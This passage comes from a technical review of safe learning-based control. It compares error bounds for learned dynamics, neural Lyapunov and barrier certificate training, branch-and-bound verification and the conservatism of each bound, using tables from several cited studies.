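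The method therefore needs Lipschitz constants, although it started without them. These include the constants of the unknown system, which data alone cannot bound from above. They also enter through the factor L_u(e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ, which grows exponentially with ΛT. For the inverted pendulum in the paper's tests, gravity makes L_x at least 14.7, L_u is 3 and T is 5 seconds, so this factor is more than 10³¹. The formula cannot give a κ below 1 unless the residual hardly varies with the state.

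Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that β can be conservative over long horizons and suggest estimating it from data, which adds a further probability of failure. In their experiments they choose κ directly, using 0.8 for a pendulum, 0.3 for a maze and 0.6 for a quadcopter. The pendulum value cannot realistically have come from the formula, and two of the three values exceed the convergence theorem's limit of 1/3. The experiments therefore test the update rule with plausible settings, but they do not test the guarantee with proven constants.

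### The three case studies

Each case study compares four controllers. One updates its margin by the rule above, one sets each new margin to the latest quantile, one calibrates its margin once and keeps it, and one has no margin. The promised coverage is 90% throughout. The table shows the last episode for the pendulum and the maze. "Covered" means the residual stayed within the margin for the whole run.

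| System and method | Final margin | Runs covered | Runs stable or safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, update rule | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, latest quantile | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum, calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum, no margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Maze, update rule | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Maze, latest quantile | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Maze, calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
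| Maze, no margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |

On the pendulum, calibrating once was enough because the residual hardly depended on the margin. In the maze, a vehicle moves between 17 round obstacles, and the true dynamics rotate its commanded velocity near each one. The shift in distribution is clear here, since a single calibration with a 90% coverage target achieved only 66.8%. The update rule restored the coverage with a margin only 6% larger.

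However, there were no collisions in either case. A residual longer than r is harmful only if it points towards an obstacle when the filter has no slack, so a loss of coverage does not always make the system unsafe. These two tests show that the margin matters and that one calibration can be statistically wrong, but only the constructed example shows the error making a controller unsafe.

In the third case, a simulated quadcopter flies between columns, and the shift is in the opposite direction. A large margin makes the quadcopter brake abruptly, which increases the effects that its model leaves out. With the initial margin of 2, it tried to avoid the course. Calibrating on those runs lowered the margin to 0.671, and the quadcopter then entered the course but got stuck. Further updates lowered the margin until it consistently got through while keeping the required distance from the columns.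 Repeated calibration can therefore also recover performance that a single calibration on unrepresentative runs would lose.

### Weighting the calibration data

Another way to handle a changed distribution is to give more weight to the calibration samples that most resemble the new situation. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) does this for a controller that plans several steps ahead. A calibration sample at distance d from the planned state and input gets weight ρ^d, with ρ at most 1. The new point gets weight 1 and an infinite score, and the bound is the weighted quantile of all the scores. A second network predicts the shape of the error, so the bound can vary with direction as well as state.

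For 90% coverage, the bound is finite only if the weights of the calibration samples add up to at least 9. If ρ < 1, the bound becomes infinite when the plan goes too far from all the samples, which is reasonable so far from the data. In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, the method was safer than one with a fixed error bound, especially outside the region of the training data.

But the guarantee becomes weaker. The probability of coverage is at least

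1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ

where wᵢ is the normalized weight of sample i. The number dᵢ is the total-variation distance, between 0 and 1, by which the joint distribution of the scores changes when sample i trades places with the new point. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero. Otherwise, the designer cannot compute the loss, because it depends on the unknown error at the new point.

This loss can remove the coverage guarantee entirely. Suppose the planned state and input are fixed in advance and the system has no noise. The new score is then a fixed number, while the calibration scores vary with the random choice of samples. If the calibration scores have a continuous distribution, every dᵢ is 1. Whenever the bound is finite, the weights wᵢ add up to at least 1 − α, so the guaranteed coverage is zero. The bound may still be good, but justifying it then requires assuming that nearby states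 have similar errors, which is again a smoothness assumption.

Pan and colleagues weight samples by age instead, so that the newest count most. This suits disturbances that change over time, such as wind. Their network learns the residual during flight, and they continually recalibrate its error bound on a separate stream of new data. In a test flight, their 38-gram quadrotor kept a safe distance from two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s.

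Their stated guarantee leaves out the loss term, although they introduce the weights because the data are not exchangeable. Computing the scores also requires the true rate of change, which they approximate from successive states. Their alternative bound avoids this approximation but needs Lipschitz constants for the unknown residual and the trajectory. Its proof also uses predictions one unit of time ahead, while the scores use predictions one sample ahead, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. If the model's error is constantly 1, the score is 0.01 and the printed formula gives a bound of only 0.02.

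The coverage target in those simulations is only 60% for each prediction, so even if every assumption held, the residual could exceed its bound in two out of five predictions.

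## Training and checking neural certificates with a margin

An error bound, whatever its source, enters the certificate as a number r or a function r(x). The designer then has to find a V or h that satisfies the robust condition. For most systems nobody can write one down by hand, so many designers train a neural network to serve as V or h, often together with a controller. Training uses only a finite set of states, so a further step has to prove that the inequality holds at all the states in between.

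### Putting the margin in the loss

For a Lyapunov function V and a controller π, the highest rate of change of V under any system in the uncertainty set is

H(x) = ∇V(x) · F̂(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖r(x)

Wei and colleagues train V and π by minimizing the average of

max(0, H(x) + ω(x) + ε)

over sampled states outside a small ball around the target. Here ω(x) is the decrease they want to prove, and ε is an extra allowance for the states between samples. They start with a large ε and reduce it gradually. Other terms in the loss keep V positive and make it nearly constant along the edge of the region of interest. The proof covers the largest level set of V that fits inside this region, and a V that is level along the edge fills more of it. Training from random weights often fails for larger systems, so they first fit both networks to a standard linear design.

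Barrier functions can be trained in the same way. Robey, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems*, impose the robust condition at states recorded from safe expert runs, with an error bound that may depend on both state and input. Their systems also make sudden jumps in state, as a walking robot does when its foot hits the ground. For a jump, the margin uses the Lipschitz constant of h near the predicted state after the jump, which can be much smaller than the constant for the whole region. They also give conditions on the data under which a function that satisfies the constraints at the recorded states is also valid between them.

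Some methods search for the worst residual during training. In continuous time with a ball as the uncertainty set, no search is necessary, because the worst residual at x points along ∇V and has length r(x). *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) uses this direction, with a bound proportional to the distance from the target, and alternates between computing perturbations and updating V. A search is more useful in discrete time, where the worst case is the highest value of V in a ball around the predicted next state.

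### Why a smaller gradient is not enough

Zhou and colleagues reduce the margin by penalizing the gradient of V in the loss. The penalty alone does not help, because scaling V down lowers the penalty but leaves the tolerated error unchanged.

The penalty does help if the loss also requires a fixed decrease. Suppose that V must fall at rate ω at some state where the closed-loop model moves with velocity f̂. Among all gradients with −∇V · f̂ = ω, the shortest has length ω/‖f̂‖ and points directly against f̂, so the penalty turns the level sets perpendicular to f̂. The tolerated error is then ‖f̂‖, the largest possible for any V at that state.

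Scaling can also speed up the final check merely by making it less precise. When Wei and colleagues halved the cap on the Lipschitz constant of V for a robot arm, the time to check the decrease fell from 9.5 hours to 5.1. But V became flatter while the numerical tolerance of the check stayed the same. They warn that the speedup from a much smaller cap comes only from a loss of relative precision.

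### Three training objectives compared

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, compare three ways to train for robustness in discrete time. They use a single function V for both safety and progress. It is at most 1 on the initial states and higher on the unsafe states, and it must fall by at least ε per step until the system reaches a goal region. The robust version requires this fall for every next state within δ of the predicted one, where δ limits the error in each coordinate. The three objectives are:

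- Search: use gradient steps to look for the point in the δ-ball where V is highest, and require the decrease there. The search may miss the worst point.
- Added margin: require an extra decrease of Lδ, where L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This covers the whole ball, but only around the training states.
- Capped slope: penalize L above a chosen cap and keep the ordinary decrease condition. V then still decreases for any δ below ε/L.

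The third objective avoids the scaling problem because ε is fixed. After training, a solver searched for states that violate the conditions, and training resumed with any it found. For each finished network, the solver determined the largest δ it could certify. The table also shows how often simulated runs reached the goal safely when an adversary chose much larger perturbations.

| Training objective | Pendulum, certified δ | Docking, certified δ | Pendulum, success at δ = 0.01 | Docking, success at δ = 0.05 |
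|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 0.0015 | 0.0094 | 39% | 34% |
| Search | 0.0078 | 0.0131 | 89% | 17% |
| Added margin | 0.0033 | 0.0156 | 69% | 86% |
| Capped slope | 0.0084 | 0.0172 | 70% | 83% |

The abstract reports a largest improvement of 4.6 times in the certified bound, which is the increase from 0.0015 to 0.0084 and makes the new bound 5.6 times the old one. It also reports a success rate 2.4 times the baseline. This comes from docking at δ = 0.03, where both Lipschitz methods raised the success rate from 41% to 100%. Training by search worked well for perturbations up to about the size used in training, but in the docking test at five times that size it did worse than no robust training. Random perturbations of up to 0.05 caused no failures with any method, including the baseline, so random tests are a poor guide to the worst case.

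The solver certified a much larger model error than the Lipschitz constant alone would allow. For the pendulum, the Lipschitz constant was capped at 3 and the margin ε was 0.005. An error of δ in both coordinates has length √2·δ and can raise V by at most 3√2·δ, so this bound guarantees a decrease only for δ below 0.0012. The solver checked the network directly and certified δ = 0.0084. The direct check is also sounder here because Wang and colleagues set V to 1.2 on all unsafe states by hand. V can therefore jump at the edge of the unsafe set, and the network's Lipschitz constant does not account for that jump.

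The certified values of δ require V to fall by at least 10⁻⁶ per step. If V has to fall by 1 in total, the proof allows up to a million steps, while the simulations counted a run as successful only if it reached the goal within 200 steps.

Wang and colleagues describe the certified perturbation as an error in the state and leave errors in the dynamics to future work. But the one-step error of a learned model also displaces the next state, so the same proof would cover any model whose error is at most δ in each coordinate. A constant δ is acceptable because the goal is a region rather than a single point. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, a δ of 0.0084 would allow an error of about 0.17 in each rate of change. The experiments do not use a learned dynamics model, so they do not show whether one could be proved that accurate.

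### Checking every state, box by box

Branch-and-bound is a common way to prove the inequality everywhere it must hold. Let Φ(x) = −H(x) − ω(x), which has to be non-negative. The algorithm starts with a box around the whole region and computes a lower bound on Φ over the box. If the bound is negative, it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half. It discards a box once the bound is non-negative, or once the box lies inside the excluded ball around the target or outside the level set to be certified. When no boxes are left, the inequality holds at every state in the level set outside the excluded ball.

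The simplest lower bound on Φ over a box is its value at the centre minus K times half the diagonal, where K is a Lipschitz constant of Φ. The value at the centre must therefore exceed zero by at least the amount subtracted. This verification slack is a second margin, in addition to the one for model error. Smaller boxes reduce the slack but take more computing time, whereas reducing r requires a better model or a better bound.

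Both margins use up the same decrease in V, so a larger error bound r requires narrower checking intervals. Take the model ẋ = −x with V = x²/2 and r = 0.2, and suppose we want to prove that V decreases for x between 0.3 and 1. With ω = 0, Φ(x) = x² − 0.2x, which has its smallest value, 0.03, at x = 0.3. A check that uses only a Lipschitz constant allows the first interval, starting at x = 0.3, to be at most 0.044 wide. A check that uses the slope at the centre and a bound on the curvature allows a width of 0.24. If r rises to 0.29, close to the tolerated error of 0.3, the smallest value of Φ drops to 0.003 and the two widths shrink to 0.0043 and 0.077, respectively.

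A tenfold drop in Φ thus makes the intervals ten times narrower with the first method but only about three times narrower with the second. With n state variables, the number of boxes can grow by a factor of 10ⁿ with the first method and 10^(n/2) with the second. For eight variables, these factors are a hundred million and ten thousand.

Wei and colleagues use bounds of the second kind, which require limits on the derivatives of V. They build V from layers whose Lipschitz constants cannot exceed 1, with a fixed scale factor, and derive formulas for the largest possible second and third derivatives. The third-derivative bound lets the algorithm use the actual curvature at the centre of each box instead of the largest curvature anywhere. For a cart balancing a pole, checking that V decreases took 13 seconds with these bounds and did not finish in four hours with Lipschitz constants alone. For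 a pendulum, Lipschitz constants were faster, taking 0.17 seconds instead of 0.71, because each box requires less computation.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a pendulum example in which a less conservative check enlarged the certified region more than training did. With a disturbance at the pendulum's input and before any training, a branch-and-bound verifier certified a region 51.2 times as large as the one certified by a classical method based on matrix inequalities. Training the certificate while keeping the controller fixed raised this to 67.5 times.

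Bounds on a network's derivatives can also be too loose to use. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, learn a dynamics model, a controller and a Lyapunov function for robot arms. They bound ‖∇V‖ by about 600 on a ball of radius 3, but the first of the two terms in their formula already comes to 600, so the correct value is higher. Even with 600 in place of the actual gradient norm, a model error of 0.01 would need a margin of 6. They rely on a statistical bound from sampled states instead of checking every state.

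### Six systems

Wei and colleagues tested their method on six simulated systems. The table shows the results for their smallest networks, checked on a graphics processor.

| System | State variables | Disturbance allowed | Radius of excluded ball | Time to check decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N m plus friction | 0.3 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 0.1 rad/s | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
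| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | friction, about 0.01 m/s² | 0.05 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | wind, 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8.4 min |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | force of 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h |

The method certified 72% of the pendulum's state region, compared with 23% for the standard linear design. For the cart and pole, it certified 5.4%, compared with 0.2%. An older solver, dReal, did not finish the decrease check for any of the three largest systems within limits of 4 to 12 hours. For the arm, checking that V is positive took 9 seconds, while checking that it decreases took 9.5 hours. The decrease check is probably slow partly because the algorithm uses only a Lipschitz constant for the controller, so some of the slack shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box.

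The algorithm also reports success if its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is negative, which slightly weakens the proof. At the edge of the excluded ball, the required decrease ω is smaller than 10⁻⁶ for the three largest systems (5 × 10⁻⁷ for the cart and pole, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the quadrotor and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the arm), so a success of this kind would allow V to rise very slowly there. Adding 10⁻⁶ to ω would prevent this.

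All six tests use known equations with an added disturbance. Wei and colleagues explain that the same proof applies to a learned model if r(x) bounds its error, and that the guarantee is then as strong as that bound. They leave finding the bound to other methods. The disturbances in the larger systems are very small compared with the error a learned model can have. Zhou and colleagues' error bound for their learned pendulum was 0.038, more than ten times the wind disturbance allowed for the quadrotor.

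### When zero loss is the proof

An ordinary loss of zero says nothing about the states between training points. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute the loss on whole sets of states instead. Their barrier function B has the opposite sign to h and must be positive on the unsafe states, at most zero on the initial states, and decreasing along trajectories wherever B = 0. In each training step, the method:

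1. passes the initial and unsafe sets through the network, enlarging the result at each nonlinear layer so that it contains every possible output
2. covers the surface B = 0 with small sets, splitting the state space and discarding parts where B cannot be zero
3. encloses all gradients of B and all velocities of the system on each small set, and multiplies the two enclosures to bound the rate of change of B
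4. penalizes the worst value that these enclosures allow.

If the loss reaches zero, even the worst values satisfy the conditions, so training ends with a proof. On 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, set-based training succeeded from all ten random starting points, in 0.5 to 19 seconds on average. On one eight-dimensional system, it took one second, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 48. On another benchmark, FOSSIL was much faster, taking 0.1 seconds while set-based training took 19. The results also depend on the settings. Set-based training never succeeded on that benchmark when the network was too simple.

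The method assumes a known system ẋ = f(x), without a control input, disturbance or model error. Extending it to uncertain dynamics looks straightforward, because step 3 already works with a set of velocities. Adding a ball of radius r to that set would include the velocities of every system in the uncertainty set, so zero loss would prove the robust condition. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do not test this extension, and the larger sets would make zero loss harder to reach.

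In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues also include the check in training. They split the state space into boxes during training and reuse those boxes in the final check. For a quadrotor that moves in a plane and does not measure its full state, the final check was more than 11 times as fast as with the previous best method, and the certified region was 164 times as large.

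### When the model changes

So far the model and its error bound have been fixed before training. Some designers train the model, the controller and the certificate together, but a proof still needs them in a definite order:

1. Fit the model and stop changing it.
2. Find an error bound for this model.
3. Train the controller and the certificate with that bound.
4. Check the robust condition at every state.

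If the designer refits the model after step 4, they need a new error bound and a new check, because the old bound was for the old residual and the old check used the old F̂. This is true even if the new model is more accurate on average, since it can still be less accurate at some states.

The old proof can survive in one case. Suppose the controller is a fixed function of the state that does not itself use the model. If the new model is within distance D of the old one at every state and input, and its error bound is r_new, every system in the new uncertainty set is within D + r_new of the old model. The old certificate therefore still works if

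D + r_new ≤ r_old

With r_old = 0.1 and r_new = 0.04, the old and new models may differ by up to 0.06. A safety filter that uses the model in its constraint does not qualify, because refitting the model changes the inputs the filter applies.

Step 3 can also undermine step 2 if the error bound holds only for an earlier controller, as in conformal calibration. The designer then has to measure the error again under the final controller and repeat the check if the bound has grown.

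Training the dynamics model together with the certificate V on a single loss can also make the model easier to stabilize but less accurate. This is because the certificate's part of the loss falls when V decreases quickly along the model's trajectories, whether or not it does so along the real system's. The error bound therefore has to come from data that was not used in this training.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that updating the controller and certificate together converges. However, their training constraint limits only the average violation of the certificate inequality over recorded data, so convergence does not show that the inequality holds at every state.

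If the model changes during operation, there is no time for a full check, which took hours for the robot arm. The controller can still recompute the margin at the current state, as Gutierrez and Hoagg do with their Gaussian process. But checking the condition at the current state does not show whether some allowed input will satisfy it at later states.

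## How much each bound costs

An error bound that is too small invalidates the proof, while one that is too large makes the controller avoid safe states or apply larger inputs than necessary to guard against errors that do not occur in the true system. This loss is called conservatism, and a tighter error bound removes only part of it.

### Where conservatism comes from

The most obvious source of conservatism is a bound that exceeds the actual residual. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, compared several bounds with the true errors of the models they applied to. For a model of a car with five state variables, using an ordinary kernel, the prediction error summed over the five variables averaged 0.51. The tightest bound averaged 5.6, and an older one averaged 3,475.

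A single error bound for all states must be large enough for the state where the model's error is largest, so the controller is more cautious than necessary elsewhere. An evenly spaced grid of samples has the same drawback.

The margin ‖∇h‖r is large enough for a residual that points in the most harmful direction. If a residual of size r pointed in a random direction, its component along ∇h would average 0.64r in size with two state variables, 0.5r with three and 0.26r with ten, and half the time that component would be harmless. Real residuals are not random, but they seldom point straight at the edge of the safe set. In the maze test described earlier, the residual often exceeded its bound without causing a collision.

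Finally, the robust condition treats each state separately, so it also covers systems whose error changes from one state to the next in the most harmful way. This can rule out systems that are perfectly stable. Consider

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + ax₂, ẋ₂ = −bx₁ − x₂

and suppose the designer knows that either a = 10 and b = 1, or a = 1 and b = 10. In both cases the state spirals in to the target. But no single V can decrease at every state in both cases, because V would then also decrease for a system that switches between them. If the system uses a = 10 and b = 1 where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the other pair elsewhere, the state grows by a factor of 1.9 with every quarter turn.

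This last source matters only if the uncertainty set links the errors at different states, for example through a shared parameter, a Lipschitz constant or a kernel. If the set only limits the error at each state to a ball of radius r, one fixed system can have the worst error at every state, and the condition has to allow for that system.

### The example system without noise

In the example system, x⁺ = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), the next state must be at least 0.05x and the input can be at most 2.05. A state is therefore feasible if the error bound η(x) satisfies

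η(x) ≤ 1.05 + 0.45x + μ(x)

where μ is the learned estimate of f. With f in place of μ, the right-hand side is the slack that a controller with perfect knowledge would have. It is at least 0.45 in the safe set. On the test range from −2 to 2, it falls to 0.13 at x = −2, to 0.16 near x = −0.78 and to only 0.0036 near x = −0.16.

Suppose that the controller learns nothing and the designer knows only that |f| ≤ 0.976. With μ = 0 and η = 0.976, every state above about −0.16 is feasible. That is 54% of the test range and includes the whole safe set. The price is control effort. At x = 0 the controller applies u = 1.976 instead of 1, which sends the state to 0.976 and raises the cost (x⁺)² + u² from 1 to 4.9. If the estimate at x = 0 is exactly right but the controller allows for an error of η, the cost is

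1 + 2η + 2η²

Here, learning lowers the cost and makes states outside the safe set feasible, but it is not needed for safety inside the safe set.

Suppose the designer knows f has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and takes noise-free samples a distance d apart. Only the lower interpolation curve matters, because a next state that is too high does no harm. Between two samples with values a and b, that curve falls to (a + b)/2 − 5d. Near a minimum of f, both samples are close to the minimum, so the guaranteed value is about 5d too low, and the slack must be at least that large.

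For the safe set, 21 samples at a spacing of 0.1 are enough. With about 150 samples over the whole test range, 98% of the range is feasible. The infeasible points lie within about 0.05 of x = −0.16, where no sample is close. The slack near x = −0.16 is 0.0036, which requires a spacing of 0.0007, or about 5,600 samples if that spacing is used over the whole range.

Nearly all of those samples are unnecessary. If the spacing were matched to the slack at each state, fewer than 100 would be enough, about half of them close to x = −0.16. A designer does not know in advance where the slack is small, but can find those states by sampling wherever the check fails, as Hsieh and colleagues do.

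With a spacing of 0.0007 and the same range for each variable, an even grid needs 31 million samples for two state variables and 1.8 × 10¹¹ for three.

### Three tubes on the same system

Teutsch and colleagues used the example system to compare their Gaussian-process bound with those of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Fiedler and colleagues. The controller collected up to 1,000 noisy measurements of f, and the success rate was the share of 1,000 test states that were feasible. All three tubes used δ = 0.001 and the norm bound B = 1, which is too low for this f.

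Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. With few data, the bound of Fiedler and colleagues did better than the new one by less than 1.1%. With more data, the new bound soon did better, because the noise factor in Fiedler and colleagues' bound grows like √N. After 1,000 measurements, the new bound gave the largest feasible region and the lowest costs, close to those of a controller with perfect knowledge.

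The comparison is somewhat unfair to Abbasi-Yadkori because the printed bound doubles the log-determinant, which makes the tube up to 1.4 times too wide when there are many samples.

In a second experiment, Teutsch and colleagues measured the size of the uncertainty region, meaning the half-width of the tube integrated over all states. The unknown function had one, two or three inputs, each between 0 and 10, and the noise limit was 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They repeated the learning 100 times with up to 1,000 random samples. Their bound gave a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting. With few samples, the bound of Fiedler and colleagues was again sometimes better, by up to 7.5%.

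The new bound's advantage over Abbasi-Yadkori's grew with the number of inputs. Using a grid makes the new bound only slightly looser as inputs are added. With 1,000 samples and a grid spacing of about 10⁻¹², the noise factor rises from about 10 with one input to about 15 with three. More inputs also leave more of the space far from any sample, where Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is loose.

Knowing less about the noise lowers the success rate far more than choosing the wrong bound does. Teutsch and colleagues repeated the control test with chi-squared noise, which has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The version of their bound made for such tails still reached a success rate of 71.6%. A version that uses only the noise variance made no test state feasible. A third version cuts off large measurements and needs a limit on f as well as on the noise variance. It worked at first, but its success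 rate fell to zero after 50 measurements because the cut-off has to rise as data accumulate.

### A rough comparison on equal data

These experiments compare Gaussian-process bounds only with one another, but the example system is simple enough to estimate how a Lipschitz bound would perform with the same data. The estimate assumes 1,000 measurements spread evenly from −2 to 2, with independent noise distributed uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and a designer who knows the noise limit.

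With the kernel from the experiment, each prediction effectively averages only about ten measurements because the lengthscale is short. The standard error is then at most about 0.1/√10. The uniform bound of Teutsch and colleagues multiplies this by roughly 10, which gives a half-width of about 0.3. The factor of 36.5 from Fiedler and colleagues gives about 1.2. The norm bound B hardly matters with this much data, since raising it from 1 to the correct 2.38 adds only about 0.01 to the half-width of the newer tube.

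For the Lipschitz bound, each measurement yᵢ guarantees that

f(x) ≥ yᵢ − 0.1 − 10|x − xᵢ|

The best guarantee comes from a nearby measurement whose noise is close to +0.1. Where f is flat, an average of about 125ℓ² measurements each guarantee f(x) to within ℓ, so the typical loss is about 0.08.

| Bound | Typical loss | Test states feasible | Cost at x = 0 | Cost at x = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
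| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Lipschitz constant of 10 | 0.08 | 98% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Tube of Teutsch and colleagues | 0.3 | 82% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Tube of Fiedler and colleagues | 1.2 | 48% | infeasible | infeasible |
| Only \|f\| ≤ 0.976, no data | varies | 54% | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The Lipschitz bound does best here, partly because the example favors it. The Lipschitz constant is exactly right, the noise often comes close to its limit, and there is only one state variable. With n variables and N measurements, the loss shrinks like N^(−1/(n+1)), so halving it takes four times as many measurements for one variable and 16 times as many for three. The half-width of a Gaussian-process tube eventually shrinks at nearly 1/√N in any dimension, so the tube does better when there are several variables and enough data.

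At x = 0.46, the bare limit on |f| is less conservative than a tube built from 1,000 measurements, because f is close to its lowest value there. A designer who trusts both bounds can use whichever guarantees the higher value of f at each state. The combined bound is never more conservative than either one, but it is wrong wherever the bound in use is wrong.

### What a tighter tube buys

Whether a tighter tube is worth having depends on the certificate. Reed and colleagues consider systems with random disturbances, and their certificate gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe. They use a function W that is non-negative everywhere, at most p on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe states. If the expected value of W rises by at most q per step from any safe state, the probability of staying safe for k steps is at least

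1 − (p + qk)

The expected value must satisfy this limit for every next state that the tube allows, so a wider tube forces a larger q. The probabilistic bound limits the noise term with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent bounded variables. A deterministic version assumes the worst-case noise instead. The experiments compared both with the earlier deterministic bound of Hashimoto and colleagues, using a pendulum under a fixed controller and a linear system with no input. For both systems, a neural network inside the kernel helped fit the model.

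| System and bound | Rise q per step | Safe for one step | Time to find W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, new probabilistic | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 136 s |
| Pendulum, new deterministic | 0.077 | 92% | 147 s |
| Pendulum, Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.499 | 50% | 2,979 s |
| Four-variable linear, new probabilistic | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 451 s |
| Four-variable linear, new deterministic | 0.172 | 83% | 2,880 s |
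| Four-variable linear, Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.249 | 75% | 13,233 s |

Small differences in q matter because they add up over time. Over ten steps, the probabilistic bound guaranteed 99.9% safety for the pendulum, with 95% confidence in the model, while the earlier bound guaranteed 0%. The new deterministic bound gives 23% by the formula above. The linear system is strongly stable, yet neither deterministic bound guaranteed any safety for it over ten steps. The tighter tubes also made the search for W up to 29 times faster.

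The ten-step comparison overstates the gain because the probabilistic certificate relies on the corollary that Teutsch and colleagues found to hold only pointwise. The 95% confidence therefore does not follow. By the grid argument, a uniform version would make the noise term three to four times as wide, and Reed and colleagues did not test how much safety would remain. The earlier bound was also at a disadvantage on the pendulum because, for numerical reasons, it had to be computed with more noise than there was.

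The network in the kernel is another weak point, although it makes the tubes much narrower, with an average of 0.40 instead of 5.6 for the five-variable car. Reed and colleagues assume that the norm bound for the ordinary kernel also holds for the new one. They support this assumption by comparing kernel values at 50,000 random points, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

For a Lyapunov condition, the gain from a tighter tube can level off early. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026), a controller explored a system with two state variables and a known linear part. Over 12 rounds, the average standard deviation fell from 0.177 to 0.052, and the certified region grew by 27.7%. Nearly all of this growth came by the fourth round, when the standard deviation was still 0.117. The later drop to 0.052 added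 less than 3%, presumably because the error no longer limited the region.

The figures from Tonini and colleagues probably understate how much model error shrinks the certified region at the start. In the first three rounds, intervals that should have contained 95% of the test points contained only 37%. A tube wide enough to be valid would have certified a smaller region, so the region's true growth would have been larger. They note that underestimated variance can make the safe set too optimistic, but they also call their certificate conservative because it assumes the worst error at every step.

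### Requiring safety for whole functions

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming a new worst-case error at every step by simulating complete candidate systems. The method draws M random functions from a Gaussian process, treats each as a possible version of the true dynamics, and uses the same function throughout a simulation. A controller is acceptable only if it is safe in all M simulations. As data arrive, the method clips the functions to the current confidence tube.

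The guarantee relies on at least one of the M functions being within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where n is the number of state variables and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function stays within ζ of zero everywhere. To allow for the remaining distance, the method also lowers the limit on the expected cost of unsafe behaviour by

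ζ√n · T²C/σ_w

where T is the number of steps, C the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the disturbance. The total cost can never exceed TC, so the lowered limit can be positive only if ζ is below σ_w/(T√n).

For the example system, a horizon of 100 steps and a disturbance of 0.1 would require ζ below 0.001. The test range contains 29 states that are two lengthscales apart, so a random function's values at these states are almost independent. Each value lies within 0.001 of zero with a probability of about 0.0008, so all 29 do with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Applying the theorem would therefore require more than 10⁹⁰ functions. A smoother kernel would reduce this number, but for most systems it would still be far too large for any computer.

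Vignola and colleagues call their requirement a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the method stayed within its safety limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model did not. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, using an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them when the number of samples is practical.

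Even with enough samples, the guarantee applies to the expected cost over many runs, so an individual run can still be unsafe. The method also needs an initial controller that is safe for every system the prior allows.

### The bounds side by side

| Bound | What the designer must know | How it shrinks with data | What it costs | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The largest effect of whatever the model omits | It does not | One worst case sets the margin everywhere | The designer overlooked an effect |
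| Lipschitz constant | An upper limit on the slope of the true dynamics, and on the noise | With the gaps between samples | The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables | The dynamics are steeper between samples |
| Gaussian process, fixed function | The kernel, the norm bound B and the type of noise | Nearly as 1/√N | About ten standard errors instead of two | B is too low, the lengthscale too long or the noise biased |
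| Gaussian process, random function | A prior over functions and the type of noise | Nearly as 1/√N | Also about ten standard deviations | The system is unlike those the prior describes |
| Gaussian process, hard noise limit | The kernel, B and the noise limit | Hardly at all once noise dominates | A wide tube if the noise is large | B or the noise limit is too low |
| Largest held-out error | That the samples represent later use | Only if the model improves | One number for all states | Rare large errors escape the sample |
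| Conformal prediction | That new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | Only if the model improves | A guarantee that ends at time T and permits some failures | The controller or the environment changes |
| Sampled functions | The kernel, B and an initial safe controller | As the tube clips the functions | More simulations than a computer can run, if the proof is to apply | No sample is close to the true system |

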